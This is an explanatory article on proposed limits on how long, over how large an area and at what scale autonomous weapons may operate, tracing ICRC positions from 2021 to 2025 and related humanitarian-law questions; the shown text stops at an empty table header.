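# Limits on duration, geographic area and scale of use for autonomous weapons

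## What an autonomous weapon does and why its effects can be hard to foresee

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Landmines fit this description, as do some guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some armed drones. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether such weapons need rules of their own. Some proposals would limit how long a weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover and how many attacks it may make.

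Some drones are built to destroy enemy radars. After an operator launches one, it circles over an area and scans for one type of radar signal. When it detects that signal, it flies to the source and explodes. The operator knows at launch what type of signal will trigger the attack, but not which radar will send it, when or from where. The radar may stand on an empty hill or beside an occupied house. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, used this kind of weapon as an example in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report on the technical side of human control.

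Autonomy here concerns only two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. A later position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, as well as software that helps a human choose targets. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if its operator picks the target. In November, the radio station KCLU reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza. A week later, the Turkish outlet Anews cautioned that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack.

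The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence. A mine that explodes under a certain weight qualifies. In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition. Most autonomous weapons at the time ran on simple software with fixed rules. The count is old, and the ICRC's 2026 paper describes AI moving rapidly into targeting since then.

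States have come close to agreeing on similar wording. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts text on autonomous weapons by consensus under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks, records a concern that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. The chair added a subparagraph to address this concern.

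According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, a system still fits the description of an autonomous weapon if an operator picks a class of targets but the system determines which objects within that class to attack. So the radar drone counts as autonomous, even though its operator chose "radars of this type".

### From activation to strike

Before launch, someone has to load a target profile, the sensor pattern that makes the weapon attack, such as a radar signal, a heat signature or a class of images. Someone may also set a search window, the time during which the weapon may find and strike a target. Some weapons also have a geofence, a stored boundary outside which they may not strike, or may not fly. Once the operator activates the weapon, it can attack without further human approval, within any limits that were set.

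The weapon's sensors then search for targets by measuring heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, depending on the weapon, and its software compares the readings with the profile. In a simple weapon, the software applies a fixed rule, such as whether a signal lies within a given frequency band. Engineers train machine-learning software on many examples instead of writing the rule by hand, and its output is often a degree of confidence. The ICRC's 2019 report gives the civilian example of a self-driving car whose software labels an object "94% pedestrian". It is hard to decide whether 94 percent is enough or 99.9 percent should be required, and the figure is itself only an estimate.

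A match triggers the strike. A drone that explodes on its target can strike only once, but a gun can resume searching. The ICRC finds that, in current practice, almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. To intervene, the supervisor needs to know what is happening around the weapon and have enough time and a working link to it. These conditions are not always met, and air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could switch them off.

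The ICRC's short position statement *Autonomous weapons* describes a target profile as a "generalized approximation of a type of target". The legal difficulty starts with this generality, because the law concerns the particular object or person that the weapon hits.

### What the law asks of the user

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three rules on attacks that matter most here.

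The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers also must not target soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

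Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack is judged by what was reasonably foreseeable when the attacker decided to launch it. Indirect harm also counts, such as the effects on a city's residents when a strike damages its power supply.

Under the rules on precautions in attack, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. If it becomes apparent after the decision to attack that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

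All of these duties fall on people. A weapon can carry out technical steps, but the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must determine whether the attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon or when its sensor finds a match. The ICRC argues for activation, because humans must make the assessments IHL requires, and after activation the weapon selects and engages targets without them. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The ICRC's view seems better, since under the alternative an attack could begin when no one is present to apply the law. A supervisor who can still abort the strike reduces this problem, but only if they can see enough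 to know that something has gone wrong.

If the ICRC is right, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The operator of the radar drone, for example, has to consider both the radar on the hill and the one beside the house.

How hard it is to foresee a weapon's effects depends heavily on the target. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, and its status rarely changes. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC assesses that a weapon set to strike such trucks carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The effects are even harder to foresee when the targets are people, because their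 status can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told KCLU that the technology does not understand such contextual signals the way a human does.

Ordinary weapons also leave their users uncertain, so the difference is one of degree. An artillery crew cannot rule out that a civilian will walk into the impact area while the shell is in the air. But the crew chose the aim point and the moment of firing, and could gather information about both. The user of an autonomous weapon has to gather information about a whole area over a whole period, and this task grows as the area or the period does.

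### Reliability and predictability

Better engineering would remove only some of this uncertainty. Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as designed under stated conditions. Predictability is how well the user can foresee what the weapon will strike, where, when and with what effects.

Suppose a weapon attacks every truck of a certain shape and never attacks anything else. Ten trucks of that shape are on the roads below, three carrying soldiers and seven carrying civilians. Even if the weapon never malfunctions or misses, seven of its ten possible targets are unlawful. A sharper sensor would not help, because the civilian trucks match the profile. If the user does not know what is on the roads, the weapon is also unpredictable in the legally relevant sense. The ICRC holds that a user who activates a weapon against military vehicles commits an indiscriminate attack if civilian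 vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user does not know what else might trigger it.

A weapon can function predictably and still have unpredictable effects, as the ICRC illustrated in 2019 with the landmine. A mine may explode every time something of a certain weight presses on it. The ICRC's report calls this predictability in the narrow sense, meaning knowledge of the process. But whoever lays the mine cannot tell who will step on it, or when, and so lacks predictability in the broad sense, meaning knowledge of the outcome. Mines have harmed civilians indiscriminately in most places where armies have used them, and in 1997 states banned anti-personnel mines. A weapon can also be predictable in its general functioning and likely effects but still break down often.

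A manufacturer can measure an autonomous weapon's reliability on a test range, but how predictable its effects are also depends on what is in the area when it is used, which a test range cannot reproduce. A good test record is therefore weak evidence about what the weapon will hit at a particular time and place.

### Software, surroundings and the enemy

Some of the unpredictability comes from the weapon's software. Even when software follows fixed rules, its behavior becomes hard to predict as designers add sensors and more complicated ways of combining their data. Machine learning makes this worse, because the user often cannot know how the system reached its output. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, starts from the widely held view that an AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A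 machine-learning model in a weapon can fail to meet both standards.

Such models are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a model might be trained on images of tanks on dry ground in summer, then used in January, when the tanks are under snow and netting, next to farm machinery that appeared in none of the images. The error rates from testing would no longer apply, and the model may still assign high confidence to its mistakes. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a system that functions predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes or when someone uses it elsewhere. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* likewise describes AI systems that behave predictably in simulated operations but produce unexpected results in the field.

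More testing helps only up to a point, because testers cannot try every input or know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Self-driving cars may need millions or billions of kilometres of driving to gather enough data on rare situations, and armies have no comparable opportunity to test weapons in battle. Some models could also keep changing after activation, and the ICRC regards weapons that do so as likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

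Changes in the surroundings would be a problem even for flawless software. A borrowed truck may go back to its owner, a family may move into the house next to the radar, and nightfall or bad weather may make the sensor work less well. Airspace and the deep sea are much simpler environments than a street because they hold fewer kinds of things, which is one reason engineers built working aircraft autopilots long before self-driving cars. The ICRC expects more and larger changes as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and the situation becomes more fluid.

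Opposing forces also have good reason to make an autonomous weapon fail. They can set out decoys, send false signals (spoofing), jam a sensor or hack the software. By contrast, people seldom try to make a self-driving car misread a road sign. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than comparable systems are in peacetime. Past performance is also a poor guide, because an opponent who has watched a weapon work will look for a way to fool it. Such efforts can exploit the software's own weaknesses, as when a new camouflage pattern exposes an image-recognition model to distribution shift.

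Limits on use reduce some of these sources of unpredictability more than others. A shorter search window leaves the surroundings less time to change, and a smaller area is likely to contain fewer things that could match the target profile by accident. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the user has misjudged. None of these limits corrects a model that mistakes a tractor for a tank, or stops an enemy from planting a decoy inside the permitted area. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that such constraints might reduce unpredictability "to some extent", and that machine learning adds unpredictability of its own. The ICRC (2021) nevertheless recommended limits on duration, area and scale. It is still an open question whether such limits can make up for what the user cannot foresee.

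## What the Red Cross recommended in 2021 and why

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. For several years it left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared military practice. On 12 May 2021 its president, Peter Maurer, announced in a speech to diplomats that it now recommended legally binding rules to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others (ICRC, 2021).

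### Two bans and four kinds of limit

One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Users who cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects. They also cannot explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person or object, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. It is unclear how many weapons this ban would cover. In a later statement on the GGE's work, the ICRC included weapons that "learn" targets during use, and "perhaps" all weapons controlled by machine learning. If the ban covered all of these, the limits would apply mostly to weapons with fixed rules, such as the radar drone.

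The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC objects to these weapons partly on legal grounds, because a person's status can change between activation and strike. It also objects on ethical grounds, because a soldier may decide not to shoot even when the law would allow it, and an autonomous weapon removes that possibility.

The history of landmines supports this ban. In 1996, states agreed to limit how long some mines could stay operable and to require precautions such as fencing and monitoring. Most states soon judged these measures inadequate for anti-personnel mines, which their victims trigger, and banned them in 1997. The comparison with a drone that flies for an hour is loose, because a mine can lie in the ground for years with nobody watching it.

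The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons through a combination of:

- limits on what the weapon may attack, for example only military objectives by nature
- limits on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area and on what scale
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing only places without civilians or civilian objects
- requirements for human supervision, so that someone can intervene and switch the weapon off in time

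The radar drone shows why the ICRC wants a combination of measures. If the target profile covers only military radars, whatever the drone hits is probably a military objective, but a family living next to the radar is still in danger. The user can protect them by choosing an area without civilians. That choice depends on what the user knows at launch, which is more likely to be complete and stay true if the area is small and the search window is short. If a car drives into the area anyway, a supervisor may be able to call off the strike. The ICRC adds that limits on time, area and scale make supervision easier.

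Limits on duration, area and scale apply only to weapons that neither of the ICRC's proposed bans covers. Limiting a weapon that targets soldiers to a five-minute search would not make it acceptable to the ICRC. The boundary with the ban on unpredictable weapons is less clear, because the ICRC would ban weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable manner. A drone may be predictable enough for a ten-minute search of a patch of desert that its user has just surveyed, but too unpredictable for a two-day search of a province. In such cases, the duration and area of use help determine whether the ban applies.

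### Current practice and military demand

The ICRC believed these limits were realistic because armed forces already followed similar ones. In 2021, most autonomous weapons spent only short periods in autonomous mode, and many were fixed in one place. Users generally kept them away from civilians, or used barriers, warning signs or exclusion zones to keep civilians out. In August 2021, the ICRC told the GGE that its proposals were in line with military practice.

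This is good evidence that the limits suit the weapons of that time, many of which defended ships, bases and tanks against incoming missiles and rockets, but weaker evidence that they suit newer weapons. The ICRC lists several reasons militaries want autonomy, including closing an area to the enemy without stationing soldiers there, continuing an attack when the enemy jams communications, and using more weapons than there are operators to control them. An army that wants drones to close a road all night would gain little from a ten-minute search window. The limits would therefore restrict armies' use of existing defensive weapons only a little, but would restrict some of the weapons they now want much more.

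Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines could comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC replies that people use the weapon in either case, and that the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who attack targets they have not specifically chosen. It concludes that autonomy makes an attack's effects even harder to anticipate. This is convincing about what the user knows at launch, but it does not prove that every autonomous attack would do more harm, since people also make bad choices when they select specific targets.

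### How human control became a set of limits

Before 2021, much of the international debate focused on the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), many states were interested in it because it was easy to understand and ambiguous enough to help them talk to each other. It also let them avoid arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. But it left undefined what would make control meaningful. A limit on time or area provides part of that definition, and an operator can set it before launch.

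Article 36, a London-based organisation that works on weapons issues, helped to develop the idea. In 2016 its managing partner, Richard Moyes, wrote a background paper on the key elements of meaningful human control and a briefing paper with Heather Roff. In June 2019 he attended a two-day workshop in Stockholm, which the ICRC held with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The workshop led to a joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), which lists Roff and Moyes's paper among earlier proposals on human control.

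Boulanin and colleagues start from the concern that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. A search window can shorten the distance in time, and a geofence can shorten the distance in space. Neither does much to improve understanding, because a user who does not know how the software picks targets will not learn it from a mission that is shorter or covers a smaller area.

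The report by Boulanin and colleagues sorts control measures into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets and tasks, limit its use in time and space, constrain its effects and allow it to be deactivated. Controls on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or keep civilians out of the area during the operation. Controls through human–machine interaction allow a user to supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues claim that together these measures can reduce unpredictability "or at least compensate for" it. In their view, the legal test is whether the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and can limit them as IHL requires.

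The ICRC named the 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues as one basis for its 2021 position, which rearranges the same material. The position makes limits on targets a separate category, turns controls on the environment into limits on situations of use, and groups deactivation with supervision. It also names scale alongside duration and area, whereas the report's summary has no separate item for scale. The larger change was political, in that the ICRC took an institutional position in favour of binding law, while Boulanin and colleagues wrote on their own behalf and left open whether states should adopt rules, standards or best practices.

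In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* (2021), the organisation Article 36 welcomed the recommendations and saw an emerging consensus that some autonomous weapons should be banned and others regulated. It found a similar structure in its own earlier work, in treaty proposals from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and in an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee. The agreement covered this overall structure but did not settle how long or how large an operation could be.

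### What counts as a specific attack

In its 2021 position, the ICRC recommended limits on duration, area and scale "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". "Attack" here is a legal term, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Distinction, proportionality and many of the rules on precautions apply to attacks, so a commander has to know what the attack is before applying them.

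Suppose an army releases autonomous weapons across a province for a month and treats the whole deployment as one attack. Its commander might then weigh the total civilian harm expected over the month against the total military advantage. A strike that would kill ten civilians to destroy one military vehicle could make little difference to those totals, although it might well be unlawful if the commander judged it separately. Limits on duration, area and scale make it harder to treat such a deployment as a single attack.

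In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), the ICRC accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon at every stage, but said that the user must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A drone may therefore fly for some time without anyone steering it, if its user could foresee and limit what it might do.

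The 2021 papers left open whether five strikes by one weapon count as one attack or five. In October 2025 the ICRC said that each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, this counts as a separate attack, even if the weapon fires several times at that target. It acknowledged that others disagree. On this view, a weapon that engages five vehicles carries out five attacks, and the user must judge all five at activation, before any of the vehicles has come into view.

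Whether every engagement counts as an attack affects how to read the Red Cross's phrase from 2021. If it does, no time limit can turn five engagements into one attack, but a tight limit can still keep the possible attacks few and similar enough for a person to judge each of them in advance.

Several states, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that the military advantage used to judge proportionality should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes are connected. If an army sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of an assault on the enemy's air defences, it may judge the advantage of each strike in light of that assault. But the attack as a whole must be "a finite event with defined limits". If the strikes are not connected in this way, the user has to weigh the advantage of each one separately.

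### Legal judgement and prediction

The limits have a legal function and a predictive one. They keep an operation small enough for a person to treat it as one attack, or as a few attacks they can judge individually. They also leave less time and room for conditions to change after launch. The 2021 background paper says that limits on area, duration and strikes help users to be reasonably certain at launch that the attack will comply with IHL, and also reduce the risk that circumstances will change during it.

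A limit can serve one function without the other. For example, a drone might be allowed to strike only once but to search 500 square kilometres for twelve hours. The cap guarantees at most one attack, so nobody can hide a bad strike among good ones. But the user still does not know where the strike will happen or who will be nearby. In twelve hours, a radar crew could drive from an empty field to a village and switch on its transmitter there.

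The reverse can happen with a very short search window. Suppose a commander activates a weapon for two minutes over a small area that contains a tank, a radar and an armoured troop carrier. The time limit serves its predictive function well, because a surveillance drone has just shown where all three are and little will change in two minutes. But if the weapon engages all three for unrelated military reasons, it makes three attacks. The tank may stand in an open field and the radar beside a clinic, so even with a short window the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage separately for each strike.

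The radars in the air-defence example might be many kilometres apart and the strikes hours apart, but their common military purpose connects them in the assessment of military advantage. Such an assault could be well defined in law and still be hard to predict.

If a treaty limited only how long a weapon could operate, users' knowledge of the area could stay accurate, but they could still activate the weapon against many unrelated targets at once. A cap on the number of attacks alone could let each weapon search for days. States can agree on what counts as an attack, but how much a short search window improves prediction is an empirical question. The ICRC (2019) had already consulted independent robotics and AI experts on technical questions of this kind.

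### How the ICRC's wording has changed

The ICRC has kept the same basic structure since 2021, but its wording has become stricter on some points and more flexible on others.

| Subject | ICRC, May 2021 | ICRC, March 2024 | ICRC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits, such as only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
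| Time and area | Limits on duration and geographical scope | Limits on time and location | Limits on duration and geographic scope |
| Scale | Limits on scale of use | Limits on the number of engagements | Limits on scale, including the number of engagements |
| Civilians | Limits on situations, such as only where civilians are absent | Limits on situations, including to avoid concentrations of civilians | Only where civilians are absent |
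| Supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same "to the maximum extent feasible", with a technical fallback | The same as in 2024 |

In 2021, the Red Cross gave the restriction to military objectives by nature as an example of a possible limit, and by 2024 it was proposing that restriction as the rule. It also proposed a condition on the presence of civilians in 2024, and tightened it in 2025 to require that civilians be absent. The later limit on the number of engagements is a smaller change than it appears, because the 2021 background paper already described scale in terms of the strikes a weapon may conduct.

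Since 2024, the ICRC's wording on supervision has been more flexible, accepting that a user may not always be able to intervene. The ICRC says a weapon that does not allow timely intervention must have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it, for example when an essential part such as a battery runs out. When nobody can call off a strike, the limit on duration may be the only thing that stops the weapon. A battery is a crude way to end an operation, though, because it might last twelve hours when the military purpose of the mission ended after one. The ICRC wants the weapon to stop functioning autonomously once that purpose has ended.

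The October 2025 paper also warns armies against relying too heavily on self-deactivation mechanisms, which do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If another feasible weapon would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike, the law may require an army to use it. An army that sets a short search window and a small area might therefore still break the law by using an autonomous weapon when a remotely controlled one would have been safer for civilians.

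A revised version, dated December 2025, adds an executive summary and editorial changes but keeps the same recommendations. In October 2025, the ICRC wrote that the opportunity to regulate these weapons before they were developed and used in conflicts was closing, but in the revised version it warns that emerging patterns of development and use may become difficult to reverse. The summary describes weapons with increasingly autonomous functions as "a fact of contemporary conflicts".

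### Why there are no figures

The ICRC's 2021 position sets no maximum in minutes, square kilometres or attacks, and neither do the restrictions it proposed in 2024 or either version of its 2025 paper. The ICRC came closest to giving a reason in August 2021, when it told the GGE that its recommendations were "not ready-made treaty text" and that states would have to work out the finer details. It did not argue against numerical limits as such in that statement.

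A single time limit would be too strict for the high seas or too loose for a town. The ICRC considers the risks to civilians easier to manage on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, than in a town. A weapon that attacks warships might search such waters for an hour while little changes around it, but ten minutes could be too long above a busy street.

The ICRC wants new law partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. A treaty that required limits on duration but gave no figures would leave much of that disagreement in place, because each army could decide for itself what counts as short. States could reduce this problem by agreeing on different figures for different weapons and surroundings, or by requiring commanders to set a figure for each operation.

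Earlier weapons treaties have set numerical limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must also be able to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. In both versions of its 2025 paper, the ICRC cites this and other treaty limits as "indicative baselines" for rules on autonomous weapons, but adds that the rules would have to reflect how these weapons function. Nine drones that search separate valleys for hours are a different case from nine submunitions that one shell releases over a group of tanks, so the ICRC is not proposing to allow nine attacks by citing the convention.

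## Limiting how long a weapon may search and strike

In 2021, the ICRC recommended limits on the duration of use of autonomous weapons, but "duration" could refer to any of three periods. Suppose a surveillance drone films a valley at 10:00 and records two military radars and no civilians. At 10:20, a commander launches a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles over an area, searching for a target to dive on. The munition arrives at 10:35 and may strike until 11:05. It finds nothing because both radars are switched off, and it crashes with its warhead intact in a field, where a farmer's plough hits the warhead the following April.

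Three clocks were running:

- The age of the assessment is the time since a person last assessed the area. At 11:05 it is 65 minutes.
- The search window, from the munition's arrival until it must stop striking, lasts 30 minutes.
- The danger period is the total time the weapon stays dangerous. It runs from launch until April.

### Which clock a limit should govern

A limit on the search window is the easiest to enforce, because engineers can build a timer into the weapon. But it does not limit how old the user's information can be. If the commander had relied on the same film and launched at 14:00, the search window would still have been 30 minutes, but the assessment would have been 4 hours and 45 minutes old when the window closed. A 30-minute cap on search windows would allow both launches.

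The limit should therefore apply to how old the assessment will be at the last moment the weapon can strike. The weapon can then search only for the time that remains when it arrives. If the commander judges that the film will stay accurate for 45 minutes, the munition must stop attacking at 10:45, which leaves it ten minutes to search after it arrives.

The law on precautions supports the same conclusion. The ICRC holds that attackers need timely information, which they must collect and analyse until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Old footage is a problem under this duty even if the weapon strikes one minute after activation.

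A limit on the age of the assessment is harder to police. A weapon's log can show when its timer started, but not whether anyone looked carefully at the valley beforehand. A commander could glance at a video feed and claim to have made a new assessment. A workable rule would have to define what counts as an assessment and require it to cover the whole area. If the surveillance drone filmed the northern end of the valley at 10:00 and the southern end at 10:15, the time limit should run from 10:00. An army could require the operator to enter the time of the oldest footage before launch, and the software would then calculate when the weapon must stop.

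The danger period needs a separate limit, because a weapon can stop searching and still explode.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A simple model shows how much the right time limit depends on the place. It assumes that changes that would overturn the user's assessment, such as a bus parking beside the radar or the radar's crew driving into a village, arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour. If a period of T hours is divided into n short slices, the chance of a change in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of no change in the whole period is about (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), the chance that the assessment still holds after T hours.

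At one change every two hours, λ is 0.5 per hour. After five minutes, λT is about 0.04 and the assessment has a 96% chance of still holding. After six hours, λT is 3 and the chance falls to 5%. The rates in this table are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumed average time between changes | Still holds after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | Longest period with at least a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
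| Ten days (open sea, far from shipping lanes) | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | About 12 hours |
| Two hours (quiet valley) | 96% | 61% | 5% | About 6 minutes |
| Five minutes (busy road) | 37% | Under 0.001% | Practically zero | About 15 seconds |

A suitable time limit depends on where the weapon is used. Five minutes would be needlessly strict at sea and far too loose over the busy road. Fifteen seconds would suit the road but rule out almost any useful search elsewhere.

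These percentages apply to the end of each period, because the ICRC requires the user to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, including one in the last minute. If the weapon strikes at a random moment during the six hours over the quiet valley, the chance that the assessment still holds is higher, about 32%.

The model makes several assumptions:

- The assessment was correct at the start. Errors already present at launch do not shrink with a shorter window.
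- The rate stays constant. In reality, a road may be empty at 07:50 and full of children walking to school at 08:00.
- Changes occur independently of each other. Refugees often arrive in groups, so an area can go from long quiet periods to many changes at once.
- Once a change has overturned the assessment, nothing restores it. In practice, the bus might drive away again.
- The user knows the rate.

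The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a commander watches the valley for an hour and sees no relevant change. If the true rate were three changes per hour, an hour without any would still occur about 5% of the time, so the quiet hour does not firmly rule out that rate. At three changes per hour, a five-minute-old assessment would have only a 78% chance of still holding. A commander who wants a limit tight enough to hold even if the estimate is somewhat wrong would have to plan for the higher rate or watch for longer.

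The model measures how long the user's knowledge stays accurate, so its result is also not the probability of an unlawful strike. The actual harm depends on what the weapon does once that knowledge is out of date. It may find no target, or it may hit a radar at the far end of the valley from where the change happened.

### Who can call off an attack that nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break the rules on distinction or proportionality. Suppose a bus full of civilians breaks down beside one of the radars at 10:40. An operator with a live picture and a working link can stop the munition. If the enemy has jammed the link, the operator may see the bus through another drone but have no way to stop the attack. If nobody is watching, it does not become apparent to anyone on the attacking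 side that the bus is there.

The treaty's wording leaves room for disagreement about such cases. The preceding subparagraph addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whereas Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must comply. SIPRI (2023) found that some aspects of how these rules apply to autonomous weapons remain unclear or disputed.

On a permissive reading, the attacker must do only what is feasible after launch. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but this does not make artillery unlawful, and the lack of a communications link would not make a drone unlawful either. However, a shell may be in the air for only a minute, while a drone may search for hours. If a relevant change occurs on average every two hours, an assessment made at launch has a 99% chance of still holding after one minute, but only a 5% chance after six hours. The permissive reading also gives armies a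 reason not to watch for changes, since a change that nobody sees creates no duty to stop the attack.

The ICRC reads the duty to cancel or suspend an attack more strictly. It argues that instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty continues after launch. When an army has two autonomous weapons available and only one allows rapid intervention, the law may require it to use that one. On this reading, the commander has to address the risk of jamming when choosing the weapon.

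Some lawyers hold that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to do it. Software that recognised the bus and broke off the attack would then satisfy Article 57(2)(b) by itself. States in the CCW have not agreed that the law requires a person to take part in selecting targets, so they can still adopt this reading. It is more convincing for recognising a bus than for judging proportionality. To decide whether harm to the passengers would be excessive, someone has to know the military value of destroying the radar at that moment, which may depend on a battle many kilometres away. An automatic abort could still save the passengers even if it did not satisfy the article by itself.

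How long the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies depends on when the attack begins, which is disputed. If it begins at activation, as the ICRC argues, the duty applies throughout the search. If it begins only when the sensor finds a match, there may be a second or less to suspend it, which is too short for any person to act.

The ICRC's reading seems stronger for long searches, because otherwise an attacker could escape a continuing duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can monitor. The comparison with a shell is reasonable for a search that lasts only a few seconds.

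A time limit ends an autonomous weapon's operation at a time the user sets in advance, whether or not circumstances have changed. It does not protect civilians, such as passengers on a bus, whom the weapon might strike before then. It cannot replace a person monitoring the weapon, but it shortens the period in which no one can respond.

### What close-in defences show

Supporters of short time limits often have in mind weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for an operator's approval. Active protection systems similarly defend tanks by intercepting rockets and missiles just before they hit.

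Each engagement is very short. A missile flying at an assumed 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. But the gun may stay in automatic mode for as long as the threat lasts, so its search window can be much longer than any one engagement. The assessment still stays recent, because the crew keeps watching the airspace and can switch the gun off.

The ICRC cites supervised close-in weapons and active protection systems as examples of weapons whose users can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, but it cautions that the conditions under which armed forces use them are not uniformly effective. Supervision is limited in practice when the whole engagement takes ten seconds and part of that time is spent identifying what the radar has detected. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous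 systems may need to work at human speed so that people can still intervene. But a gun that had to wait for a person would often fire too late to stop a missile, so the crew does much of its legal work beforehand, when it decides whether the airspace is clear enough to use automatic mode.

Phalanx is thus a precedent for continuous supervision more than for a time limit. It does little to justify letting a drone search unsupervised for 30 minutes, even if the gun spends longer than that in automatic mode. Civilian objects are also easier to confuse with targets when a drone is searching for military vehicles, because many civilian vehicles look similar, whereas few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile.

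### Time limits in the law on mines

States have set time limits on weapons that people cannot supervise. The oldest is in the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), which covers sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. Unanchored mines drift, so the convention forbids laying them unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

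The hour starts when the crew stops controlling the mine, not when the mine enters the water, so a crew could keep its mines live for as long as it controlled them. This makes the Hague rule the closest treaty precedent for limiting how old the assessment of a weapon's surroundings may be, although losing control of a mine differs somewhat from losing track of what is around it.

For anchored mines and torpedoes, the convention uses an event instead of a fixed time limit. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss. A modern equivalent would be a drone that stops attacking when it loses its communications link or leaves its permitted area. The rule for anchored mines that stay in place is much weaker. States promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time and, if the mines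 are no longer under surveillance, to notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

The treaty applies only if every party to the war has joined it, and according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. States whose mines did not meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The treaty also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law on sea mines.

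*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's rules on landmines, limits how long anti-personnel mines may stay active when an army delivers them remotely, for instance by artillery or aircraft. No one can fence off such mines in advance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

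| Weapon | When the clock starts | Limit | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
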